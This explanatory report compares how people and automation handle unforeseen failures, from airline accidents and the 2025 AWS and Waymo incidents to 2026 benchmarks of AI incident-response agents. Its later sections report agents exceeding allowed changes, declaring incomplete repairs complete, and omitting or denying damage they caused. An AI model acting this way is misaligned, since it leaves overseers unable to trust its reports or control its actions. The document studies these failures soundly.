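Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) tested surprise more directly in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. They recruited 20 airline pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flying hours, and focused on stalls. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. To recover, the pilot must lower the nose, which may feel wrong in an aircraft that is already falling. The pilots received a briefing on the recovery procedure and practised it in the simulator immediately before the test.

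Each pilot then faced the same stall twice. A strong tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator secretly adjusted the controls to push the nose up. In one trial, the pilots knew a stall was coming. In the other, they believed they had moved on to an experiment about spatial illusions, and just as the stall began, the researchers asked them to look away from the instruments and rate how sick they felt. Half the pilots did the surprise trial first. Landman and colleagues checked four parts of the recovery.

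| Part of the recovery | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by lowering the nose, without strong roll or rudder inputs | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Responded properly to stall warnings and avoided causing new ones | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim control to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

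The pilots carried out 58% of these steps when they expected the stall and 25% when they didn't, and none did better when surprised. Their first response took 4.1 seconds in the surprise trial and 2.0 seconds when they expected the stall, though the distraction must account for some of the difference. They didn't report significantly more anxiety in the surprise trial, so fear doesn't seem to explain the result. One pilot said he had a different "mental image" of the task and "had to switch".

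Surprise made the pilots worse at following the procedure, but all 20 still recovered without coming near the aircraft's safety limits, and they lost only about 185 feet more height when surprised. Landman and colleagues acknowledge that the short practice session hadn't made the pilots fully proficient, and that more thorough training might protect against surprise.

A stall is one of the best-known emergencies in flying, and these pilots had just practised it, so surprise can spoil the response even to a familiar failure. Automation has an advantage here because it carries out the same steps at the same speed whether or not anyone expected to need them, but it will also carry them out when they are the wrong steps.

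### Qantas 32 and Air France 447

People often cite two Airbus accidents, 17 months apart, to show crews at their worst and best. In the first, a brief and familiar fault led to the deaths of everyone on board. In the second, the crew landed safely despite damage that no written procedure covered.

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. At 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. When the readings stopped agreeing, the autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at night without reliable speed readings.

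The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. According to the French accident investigators' final report, published in 2012, at least some of the speed readings were correct again within about a minute of the fault. A stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, but the crew never said they were in a stall. The warning then stopped because the aircraft was flying so slowly that its computers rejected the measurements the warning relied on. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the measurements became valid again and the warning came back. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, but didn't work out what was happening either. The aircraft hit the ocean less than three minutes later.

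The problem was already known. Airbus had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, and Air France had begun replacing the tubes on its aircraft only days before the accident. The investigators studied 13 earlier cases in which similar aircraft temporarily lost their airspeed readings in cruise, and all of them ended safely. Flight 447 is therefore not typical of how crews respond, but it shows how a crew can turn a fault that would have passed within a minute into a fatal accident. Holding the nose and engine power roughly where they had been would probably have kept the aircraft safe, and a computer can do that without knowing the airspeed.

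On 4 November 2010, an engine burst on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, a few minutes after it left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people on board. Fragments tore through the wing, cut wiring, and damaged the fuel, hydraulic and braking systems. The aircraft's monitoring system displayed dozens of messages, many with a checklist attached. Airbus had foreseen most of these failures individually, but not all of them at once.

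The aircraft could still fly, so the crew stayed near Singapore and worked through the checklists for about 50 minutes. Five pilots were in the cockpit because two senior captains were on board to carry out checks. One pilot went back to the cabin to look at the wing. When the checklists called for moving fuel between tanks, the crew decided not to, because they couldn't be sure the damaged fuel system was safe to use. A program for calculating the landing distance gave no answer until they corrected the information they had entered. It then predicted that they would stop with 100 metres of runway to spare. They tested how the aircraft handled at low speed before trying to land, and touched down nearly two hours after take-off with nobody hurt.

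The crew improvised when they decided to leave the fuel where it was, but automation also helped a great deal. The autopilot flew the aircraft most of the time, the monitoring system showed what had failed, and the checklists were mostly right. The pilots contributed the judgment that some instructions no longer made sense in an aircraft with a hole in its wing. The PARC/CAST group names the flight as one of the rare cases in which a crew had to rely on its own knowledge, skills and experience.

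The Qantas crew also had about 25 times as long to respond as the Air France crew, and they knew from the start that something had broken. They may have been more capable, but we can't separate ability from circumstances by comparing two flights. Chandra and colleagues studied Qantas 32 and four other accidents and concluded that both experience and time pressure affect how well crews respond. They call their conclusions somewhat speculative because accident reports don't record everything the pilots were thinking.

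In the ditching of US Airways flight 1549 in January 2009, the captain and the automation did different parts of the job. After birds disabled both engines, the captain chose to land on the Hudson River. American investigators judged this the option most likely to be survivable, and said the aircraft's automatic stall protection also helped as he brought it down. The Air France crew had lost that protection when their speed readings failed.

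### A system that takes over at the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented, are concentrating on a target or have passed out in a tight turn. In 2014, the US Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in F-16s to prevent these crashes.

Auto GCAS continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. It also calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began an emergency climb now. While that escape path stays safely above the ground, the system does not intervene. When the escape path's clearance is almost gone, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot. The engineers made it wait until a competent pilot would already have acted, because pilots would switch off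 a system that kept interfering with deliberate low flying.

During a training flight over Arizona in 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. His F-16 dived towards the ground and accelerated past the speed of sound. His instructor, flying another aircraft, saw the dive and shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive as the student was regaining consciousness. The instructor had detected the failure and knew the remedy, but could not control the student's aircraft.

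By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer credited Auto GCAS with saving more than ten pilots. This is much stronger evidence than the 48.8 million interventions in the NASA estimate, because Auto GCAS acts only when a crash is seconds away and the pilot hasn't responded, which leaves much less doubt about what would have happened otherwise. The system has one task, and its designers knew in advance what the danger was, how to measure it and which manoeuvre would almost always help. It can't decide where to land an aircraft with no engines, so its record doesn't mean that it flies better than a pilot.

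### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Automation can also cause a failure that it can't repair. Amazon Web Services rents out the computers that run thousands of websites and apps. On the night of 19 October 2025, one of its main databases became unreachable in northern Virginia, its oldest and busiest region, and many well-known services around the world stopped working. Amazon published an explanation of the cause a few days later.

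Other programs find the database by looking up its name in the internet's address system, which returns a list of numerical addresses. Amazon had automated the upkeep of this list. One program drew up plans for what the list should contain, and another applied them. Amazon ran three copies of the second program so that the work would continue if one failed.

That night one copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it acted, a second copy had installed a much newer plan. The slow copy replaced that newer plan with its old one. The second copy then ran a routine clean-up that deleted the old plan because it was out of date. This emptied the list of addresses and left the automation in an inconsistent state, unable to install any more plans. As with the server agent that shortened the billing logs, the failure came from the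 timing and combination of ordinary steps.

The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers had traced it to the address list by 12:38 a.m. and restored the list by hand at 2:25. The trouble continued because the system that starts new virtual machines depended on the database and had lost track of many of the physical servers it managed during the outage. When the database came back, the system tried to reconnect to all of them at once and fell so far behind that its attempts timed out before they finished.

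Amazon says its engineers had no established procedure for recovering from this. They tried several remedies, and at 4:14 a.m. began limiting incoming work and restarting selected parts of the system, which brought the servers back under control by 5:28. Later that morning, automatic health checks began removing working equipment from service because new machines' network connections weren't ready. At 9:36 the engineers switched off the automatic removal. Most services were back to normal by early afternoon, about 14 hours after the failure began. Amazon also disabled the automation that had emptied the list, worldwide, until it could fix the fault.

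The engineers dealt with a novel failure that the automation had caused and couldn't undo. They could examine the whole system to find out why it was stuck, whereas the automation, unlike today's AI agents, could only follow steps that programmers had written. But the engineers' improvisation was slow, and customers suffered from the delay. If somebody had foreseen an empty address list, a simple rule against installing one could have prevented the outage. Amazon's account also omits how often the same automation had repaired ordinary faults without anyone noticing, just as accident statistics omit the malfunctions that pilots manage.

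### Which conditions favour people?

The most obvious difference is how much time people have. The Qantas pilots and Amazon's engineers had hours, while the unconscious student had seconds. Even alert people are slower than designers may expect. Chandra and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment in which private pilots flew a light-aircraft simulator whose autopilot failed in various ways. When the autopilot's pitch trim ran away and pushed the nose up, 25 pilots took 10.5 seconds on average to respond. They took another 35 seconds to pull the circuit breaker, the only lasting remedy, and the slowest took 110. In certification tests, American regulators generally allow pilots three seconds between noticing an autopilot malfunction in cruise and correcting it.

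But extra minutes help only if people can tell what has gone wrong, or at least that something has. In the same experiment, the pilots found a slow drift of the nose harder to diagnose than a rapid roll. The Air France crew had more than four minutes, plenty of time to lower the nose, but the warnings misled them. On Qantas 32, the damage was far worse but much easier to see. A fault that is hard for people to see is also hard for automation to detect, since both depend on the same sensors. But a person can sometimes find another source of information, as the Qantas pilot did when he went to look at the wing.

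Whether people or automation will do better also depends on whether the designers foresaw the failure. If they know what the danger looks like and which response is nearly always right, automation will usually carry out that response faster and more reliably than a surprised person. The ground collision system is built on this principle. On Air France 447, the designers had foreseen the failure but left it to the pilots, who had to recall a rarely used procedure within seconds of the autopilot disconnecting. People are more useful when the designers foresaw the parts of a failure but not the combination, as on Qantas 32, or missed it altogether, as at Amazon. If a failure is both unforeseen and very fast, neither people nor automation can be relied on to find the right response, and the best hope is a general limit that contains the damage.

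Finally, the people must still be able to act. The Qantas pilots had enough working controls to land, and Amazon's engineers could edit the address list and switch off the automation that maintained it. Barshi warns that designs meant to protect a system from human error can take this ability away. The student's instructor couldn't reach the controls, so skill wouldn't have helped. The engineer who gets the call at 2:40 has more time, but that helps only if she can still log in and the agent can't undo what she does.

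## What makes human response fail when it is needed?

People who have the time and access to deal with a failure may still respond badly. An engineer who has left the servers to an AI agent for two years may have forgotten how they work, or may not know what the agent did on the night of the failure. Or she may know the servers well but receive fifty calls for help at once. Practice can keep her skills fresh, but she would still be unable to answer all the calls.

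### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mostly about industrial plants, is the classic account of how automation weakens the people who oversee it. Bainbridge observed that designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks that the designers can't think how to automate. The operators end up watching the automation and taking over when something goes wrong.

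Taking over requires skills that people keep only by using them. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of only monitoring the process, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. He will also have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

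Knowledge of how a plant behaves fades too, and people acquire it mainly by trying things and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations couldn't be expected to have. Likewise, the server company's engineers can still draw on what they learned before the agent arrived, but their replacements won't have that experience.

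Even a skilled operator may be out of the loop, meaning they have lost track of what the automation is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. At 2:40 the engineer may know how the servers normally behave but not what the agent changed at midnight.

Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. And when a computer makes decisions faster than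 people can, and weighs more factors, Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for people to check each decision as it happens.

She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may require the most spending on training. In her paper, she argues from examples and other people's experiments, and she doesn't measure how much worse people become.

### Do people do worse when their automation fails?

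In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their 2014 analysis, which pooled 18 experiments comparing more and less automated versions of the same task. With more automation, performance was generally better while the automation worked and worse when it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

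On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, the average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 while the automation worked, and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task themselves. The second figure comes from only nine experiments, five of which showed the effect. In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students.

The harm seemed greatest when automation went from giving people information to choosing what to do. For the server company, this would be the difference between an agent that lists the likely causes of a crash and one that selects the repair. For that shift, the correlation between automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but this figure came from only two experiments.

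Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, disputed the effect after finding that more automation did not make professional operators worse at handling failures in a full simulator of a nuclear power station. Wickens and colleagues reply that the study did not test a failure of the automation, which guided operators through a procedure and kept working while a valve in the plant stuck. The operators also reported feeling more out of the loop when they had more automation. Still, Wickens and colleagues accept that the evidence from complex, realistic work is ambiguous.

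Their objection about the valve seems right, and it matters for AI. An agent that helps an engineer repair a broken disk may well improve her response, as the procedure system might have done for the nuclear operators. But if the agent itself caused the damage, she can no longer rely on its help and has to work out what it did.

### Which skills fade?

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator, with and without their usual automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, although only two said they ever practised with all the automatic aids switched off.

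They were much worse at keeping track of the flight. When they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum permitted height.

The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures. The pilots nearly always said that something was wrong, but many didn't go on to find out what. When one altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, five pilots never checked the others, and all five strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. In another test, all the airspeed readings became unreliable, much as on Air France 447. Fifteen of the 16 pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning, and half set it off at least four times.

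Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often during the session made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but weaker pilots might simply be more prone to both wandering thoughts and mistakes. The researchers had no earlier test of the same pilots, so they couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost.

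During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI can now mark suspicious growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4%.

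That is a large fall, but the study was observational. Nobody assigned doctors or patients to the two periods at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before AI and 30.0% after it. Six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

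The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. That would be little help to overseers, who are more like the Polish doctors. They work with the AI until it fails, so they don't have a few months to recover their skills before they have to respond.

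### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis there treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer.

These assistants don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one assistant for every 43 cars, which is enough if few cars need help at once.

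In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that some traffic lights had failed by noon without causing its cars much trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal. Answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., its cars in the affected area stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, though ordinary traffic jams caused some of these stops. Over 96% of the 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

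The delays had serious effects. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was also slow, and the city once waited almost an hour for a response. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quotes Mayor Daniel Lurie as saying he had called Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road. SFCTA also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably confused the number of stops with the number of cars, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

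Most of the driving on 20 December went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days. They had worked in smaller power cuts, but this time they left many cars blocking the road. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

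### Why a queue can suddenly get out of hand

A small example shows why smaller power cuts gave so little warning. Its numbers are invented because none of the seven driverless-car companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often remote assistants step in (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

Suppose ten assistants each need two minutes per call. Together they can answer 300 calls an hour, and on a normal day they get 60.

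| Calls per hour | Share of capacity | Wait for a car that calls one hour after the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (normal) | 20% | Almost none |
| 240 (four times normal) | 80% | About 25 seconds on average |
| 600 (ten times normal) | 200% | About an hour |

At four times the normal rate, the team keeps up, though calls sometimes bunch together and cause short waits. At ten times the normal rate, 600 calls arrive each hour and the assistants answer 300, so the queue grows by 300 an hour. A car that calls ten minutes into the surge waits about ten minutes, and one that calls after an hour waits about an hour. If calls then return to normal, the backlog shrinks by 240 an hour and takes another 75 minutes to clear.

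In a real queue, a waiting car can't call again, which slows the queue's growth, but it may block other cars and cause them to call. Some robotaxis were blocking others that evening, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a university centre on technology law. Assistants may therefore need to free certain cars first, which is hard if they deal with each car separately.

The company in the example would need at least 20 assistants to keep up with 600 calls an hour, and most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. If the cars could handle two-thirds of the extra calls themselves, the team would face 240 calls an hour and could manage with ten. Waymo has chosen this kind of solution. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests, and staff get an alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. Waymo doesn't say how much these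 changes would have reduced the surge.

The same thing can happen to the engineer at the server company. If she oversees 50 agents that fail independently, she will usually get one call at a time. If all 50 receive the same faulty update, they may all call her at once.

### Should AI agents take the first call?

In 2026, engineers who keep software services running debated whether AI agents should respond to incidents before people do. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, quotes Boris Tane, who has started a company based on the idea that they should. Tane wants agents to investigate alerts, fix what they can, and wake a person only for "something genuinely novel", with the evidence already gathered.

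This would reduce the number of calls people have to answer and spare them a lot of interrupted sleep. But it also divides the work almost exactly as Bainbridge described, with machines doing the routine repairs and people getting the hardest cases.

Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, argues that engineers safely learn how their systems fail by handling routine incidents. He predicts that agents will reduce the average repair time while complex incidents take much longer. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year, of which 95 take half an hour each and five take four hours. The average is about 40 minutes. If agents cut the routine repairs to five minutes but the five hard ones now take eight hours, the average falls to about 29 minutes. A manager who looks only at the average will think the company handles incidents better, although its worst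 ones last twice as long.

Hochstein, who writes about software failures, is more worried about what agents will do before they call anyone. An agent can't repair a system without permission to change it. If it misunderstands the problem, its repairs may make things worse, and the people who take over will have to deal with both the original fault and the failed repairs. They may even have to contend with an agent that is still trying to make repairs. Knight Capital's technicians made a similar mistake when their attempted repair spread the fault to seven more servers.

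Both men are predicting, and neither offers data on incidents that agents handled first. Kalache recommends incident simulations as a solution, and his employer has a partnership with a company that runs them. Still, Hochstein identifies a real weakness in Tane's plan, which relies on the agent to recognise that a problem is novel. People often fail to do that when a new failure looks like an old one. A company could instead require the agent to call someone after its first failed repair, whether or not it recognises the problem as novel.

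### How can responders stay in practice?

Bainbridge's simplest suggestion was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. The server company could switch off the agent one day a week and let the engineers handle the crashes. Repairs would be somewhat slower that day.

It matters which skills people practise. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who retested trained pilots after four months without flying. The pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skills, but their memory for procedures and their other mental skills had deteriorated significantly. This suggests that the engineers should spend their manual day finding out why programs crashed rather than retyping the restart command.

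Another option is to involve people in every diagnosis. The agent could gather the evidence and suggest causes, then leave an engineer to choose the repair. The pooled experiments give this some support, because performance after a breakdown seemed to suffer most when automation chose the action. But someone would then have to get up for every crash at night. Kalache suggests that engineers ask the agent afterwards how it reached its diagnosis, though he says explanations can't replace practice.

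Engineers can also cause failures on purpose, which is called fault injection or, often, chaos engineering. They might shut down a working server to see whether people and software recover. Bainbridge warned against making automation fail more often just to keep its operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. She cited an experiment in which people with a computer aid did worse than people without one, because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. The server company can avoid much of this problem by breaking a server while the agent is switched off.

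The engineers could use a simulator to practise catching the agent's own mistakes. In a 2008 laboratory experiment with 24 people, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that those who had seen an automated adviser fail during training checked its later advice more carefully, though still not thoroughly enough. This is direct evidence that rehearsing failures changes how people monitor automation, but the study was small.

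Drills are the most common remedy, and the evidence for them is mixed. American airline captains have recurrent training or a check every six months. But the pilots in Casner's 2014 study who said they practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better than the others when their instruments failed. The researchers suspected that such training covers only a few familiar failures. The safety researcher David Woods told a pilots' conference in 2012 that he and others had been recommending practice with "a cascade of events" since the mid-1990s, and that the industry still hadn't taken the advice seriously (reported in Rosenkrans, *Top-Level Automation*, 2012).

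No trainer can simulate a failure that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge proposed teaching general strategies, using faults that the trainer knows about and the trainee doesn't. An engineer who has faced twenty unfamiliar faults may learn to secure the backup and cut off the agent's access before she looks for the cause, and that habit would also help in a failure nobody had foreseen.

Drills can also reveal an overload before it happens. According to Smart Cities Dive, the law professor Matthew Wansley co-wrote a paper in October 2025, two months before the San Francisco power cut, proposing that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies. A drill that is too small could miss the problem. In the queue example, with four times the usual number of calls, waits would be only 25 seconds and the team would appear ready.

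## How well do AI systems anticipate failures and repair them today?

Boris Tane's plan to have AI agents answer alerts before people do makes sense only if the agents can repair most failures safely. Researchers tested this several times in 2026 by deliberately breaking live software and asking agents to fix it. They have also tested AI predictions, but mostly on questions that somebody had already thought to ask.

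### Forecasts, software flaws and hazard lists

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares how well models and people estimate the probability of future events. It uses the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 0.04, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people chosen for their strong records, and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. It estimated that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

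A forecasting question has to name the event it asks about, so a forecasting test can't include a failure that nobody has described. The server company would have benefited from the question "Will the agent shorten the activity logs and spoil our invoices?", but anyone who could write that question would already have thought of the failure. Good forecasters could help a company estimate how likely each failure on its list is, which the two hospital teams did badly, but they wouldn't necessarily think of failures that are missing from it.

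Finding flaws in software is closer to anticipating a novel failure, because the searcher has to discover the problem as well as judge it. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, which the American defence research agency DARPA held in August 2025, automated systems found 54 of 70 flaws the organisers had planted in open-source programs, and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws the organisers didn't know about.

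Those 18 were new, but a security flaw usually belongs to a known class, such as a program writing data outside the memory set aside for it. A system can also check many of its guesses by running the program on a suitable input and seeing whether it crashes. Neither advantage helps much with the logs and the invoices, where both programs do what their designers intended.

AI can also draft hazard analyses. In 2023 Simon Diemert and Jens Weber asked ChatGPT to suggest causes of hazards in three versions of a simple system, and concluded that such models may be useful to human analysts. But they judged the suggestions on paper, so their experiment, like most premortem studies, can't show whether the suggestions would have prevented failures.

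### How researchers test a repair

The best recent test of AI responders is *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026). It sets 20 repair tasks across an online shop, a business management program, and a workplace chat application modelled on Slack. The first two are open-source programs that companies use. The researchers built the chat application themselves, with 45 services that depend on each other.

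Each trial starts with a fresh copy of the application and simulated users sending it requests. The researchers introduce one or more faults, such as a limit on database connections that is too low for the traffic. Some faults cause trouble immediately, while others appear only as the load grows. The agent gets a short description of the problem and an hour to solve it. It can read the system's logs and measurements but can change only certain things.

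Once the agent stops, the simulated users keep sending requests for three minutes while a program checks that the application answers them quickly and without errors. Depending on the task, the program restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see if the repair holds. It also checks that the agent hasn't damaged any data or changed anything it wasn't allowed to. Without these safety checks, an agent could fix an overloaded queue by deleting all the jobs in it, which would stop the alarm but lose the customers' orders.

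The agent has to pass both sets of checks. To make sure the checks worked, the researchers ran each task with a known correct repair, which had to pass, and with no repair, which had to fail.

The best configuration, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one of its higher reasoning settings, passed 64.3% of the time. Averaged over all its settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 54% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 44%. The weakest of the ten models, from xAI and Meta, passed 26%. The margins of error are wide because there were only 20 tasks, and newer models are already available. Still, a company that had put the best of these agents on call would have had to deal with its failures roughly one time in three.

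### Why agents with the right repair still fail

The agents took their first correct step after a median of 3.3 minutes, and in 55% of the trials they carried out every step of the known repair. But 41% of those trials still failed.

In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the application had recovered. Sometimes a backlog was still clearing. More often, the fault had left damage, such as duplicate records, that the agent didn't clean up. In nearly all the rest, the agent broke a safety rule, often by going on to make another change. Some agents raised the connection limit to a suitable level and then raised it again, beyond what the database could safely handle. Agents that left the system alone after a complete repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that changed something else.

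Agents had particular trouble recognising when a repair was incomplete. On the 12 tasks with more than one fault, Fu and colleagues compared each agent's pass rate with how much of the known repair it carried out.

| How much of the known repair the agent carried out | Trials | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 964 | 53% |
| Part of it | 595 | 2.5% |
| None of it | 220 | 0% |

The agents declared 549 of the 595 partial repairs (92%) complete. This is a problem for Tane's plan, because in those cases the agent would have closed the incident without waking the engineer. More reasoning helped only slightly. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% on the lowest setting to 43.8% on the highest, while the average cost of a trial more than doubled.

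An engineer who is called in will want to know what the agent has already changed. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested small models that anyone can download on ordinary database jobs with hidden hazards. In at least 20% of the trials where an agent caused damage, it left no usable account of what it had done, mostly because it ran out of turns before writing its report. At least 4% of the reports that agents did write missed or denied the damage. Larger models may well report more reliably, but a company could avoid depending on agents' reports by recording every command automatically.

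### One fault at a time or sixty in an hour

Other tests give very different success rates, partly because they measure different things. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that on SREGym, which gives an agent one incident at a time, leading agents have identified the cause of up to 72.6% of faults and repaired up to 78.5%. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running.) An agent can repair a fault without correctly identifying its cause, for instance by restoring the previous version of a program. SREGym counts a repair as successful if the fault is gone and the system is healthy again. According to Fu and colleagues' comparison, it doesn't check whether the repair survives a restart or whether the agent changed something it shouldn't have. Agents may therefore do better on SREGym than on Incident-Arena simply because SREGym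 is more lenient.

SRE-Marathon is a much harsher test, in which Tian and colleagues introduce about 60 faults in an hour. Around six are active at a time, and sometimes as many as 11. Each fault lasts 4 to 12 minutes before the researchers remove it. The agent is not told when a fault begins. It runs every two minutes, reads the accumulated alerts, and has 110 seconds to work out what is wrong and respond.

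For each fault, the agent earns a third of the marks for linking it to the right alerts, a third for identifying the cause, and a third for repairing it before the researchers remove it. An agent that diagnosed every fault and repaired none would therefore score 66.7 out of 100. The highest-scoring of the ten methods got 41.3 and repaired under 2% of the faults. The highest repair rate was 2.4%, achieved by a "runbook", a fixed set of rules with no AI in it.

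Some agents made matters worse. With one of the models, four methods left users with 24% to 50% more failed or slow requests than if nobody had attempted a repair.

These results probably understate what AI can do now. Tian and colleagues used two fairly cheap models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and spent less than $8 on each run. They ran the coding programs Codex and Claude Code on these two models instead of the strongest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. The time limits also mattered. In one run, an agent found the faulty service, tried two useless changes and a third that the system rejected, then restored the previous version. The researchers removed the fault two minutes later, before the repair had taken effect.

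Tian and colleagues also tried one simple agent, running on Kimi K2.5, with fewer faults.

| Faults in the run | Score out of 100 | Faults the agent diagnosed and repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38.9 | 16.7% |
| 10 | 34.8 | 6.7% |
| About 60 | 25.4 | 0% |

The shorter runs differed in other ways too, so the number of faults may not explain the whole decline. But the agent seemed to become overloaded, as Waymo's remote assistants did. During the long run, the number of reports it filed each time it woke rose from about four to about 35, while the amount of repair work it did barely increased. Companies can add agents much faster than they can hire engineers, which would help with a long queue. But several agents repairing the same system might undo each other's work, as three copies of one Amazon program did in October 2025.

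Sixty faults an hour is also far more than an engineer would normally face. The researchers chose that rate to strain the agents, and a person working alone in two-minute bursts would probably do badly too.

### Finding the cause is the easier half

AI systems do much better when they only have to find the fault. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave them recorded data from 90 incidents and asked which component was at fault. Three of the stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, ranked a correct component first in 74% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the program that ran it. The best statistical method did so in 39% of cases, and random guessing would be right in about 5%. However, the researchers left out incidents with several faults, which agents handled poorly on Incident-Arena.

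Bi and colleagues also compared agents that could investigate freely with agents that followed a procedure set by their designers. On three mid-range models, the free agents were right in 65% to 77% of cases and the agents with a set procedure in 16% to 53%. One of the agents with a set procedure could choose only among steps its designers had written, so if the procedure it picked had no step for reading the logs, it never read them. Agents of this kind still had the limitation that Fitts and colleagues saw in the machines of 1951, while the free agents were more accurate because their designers had planned less of the investigation.

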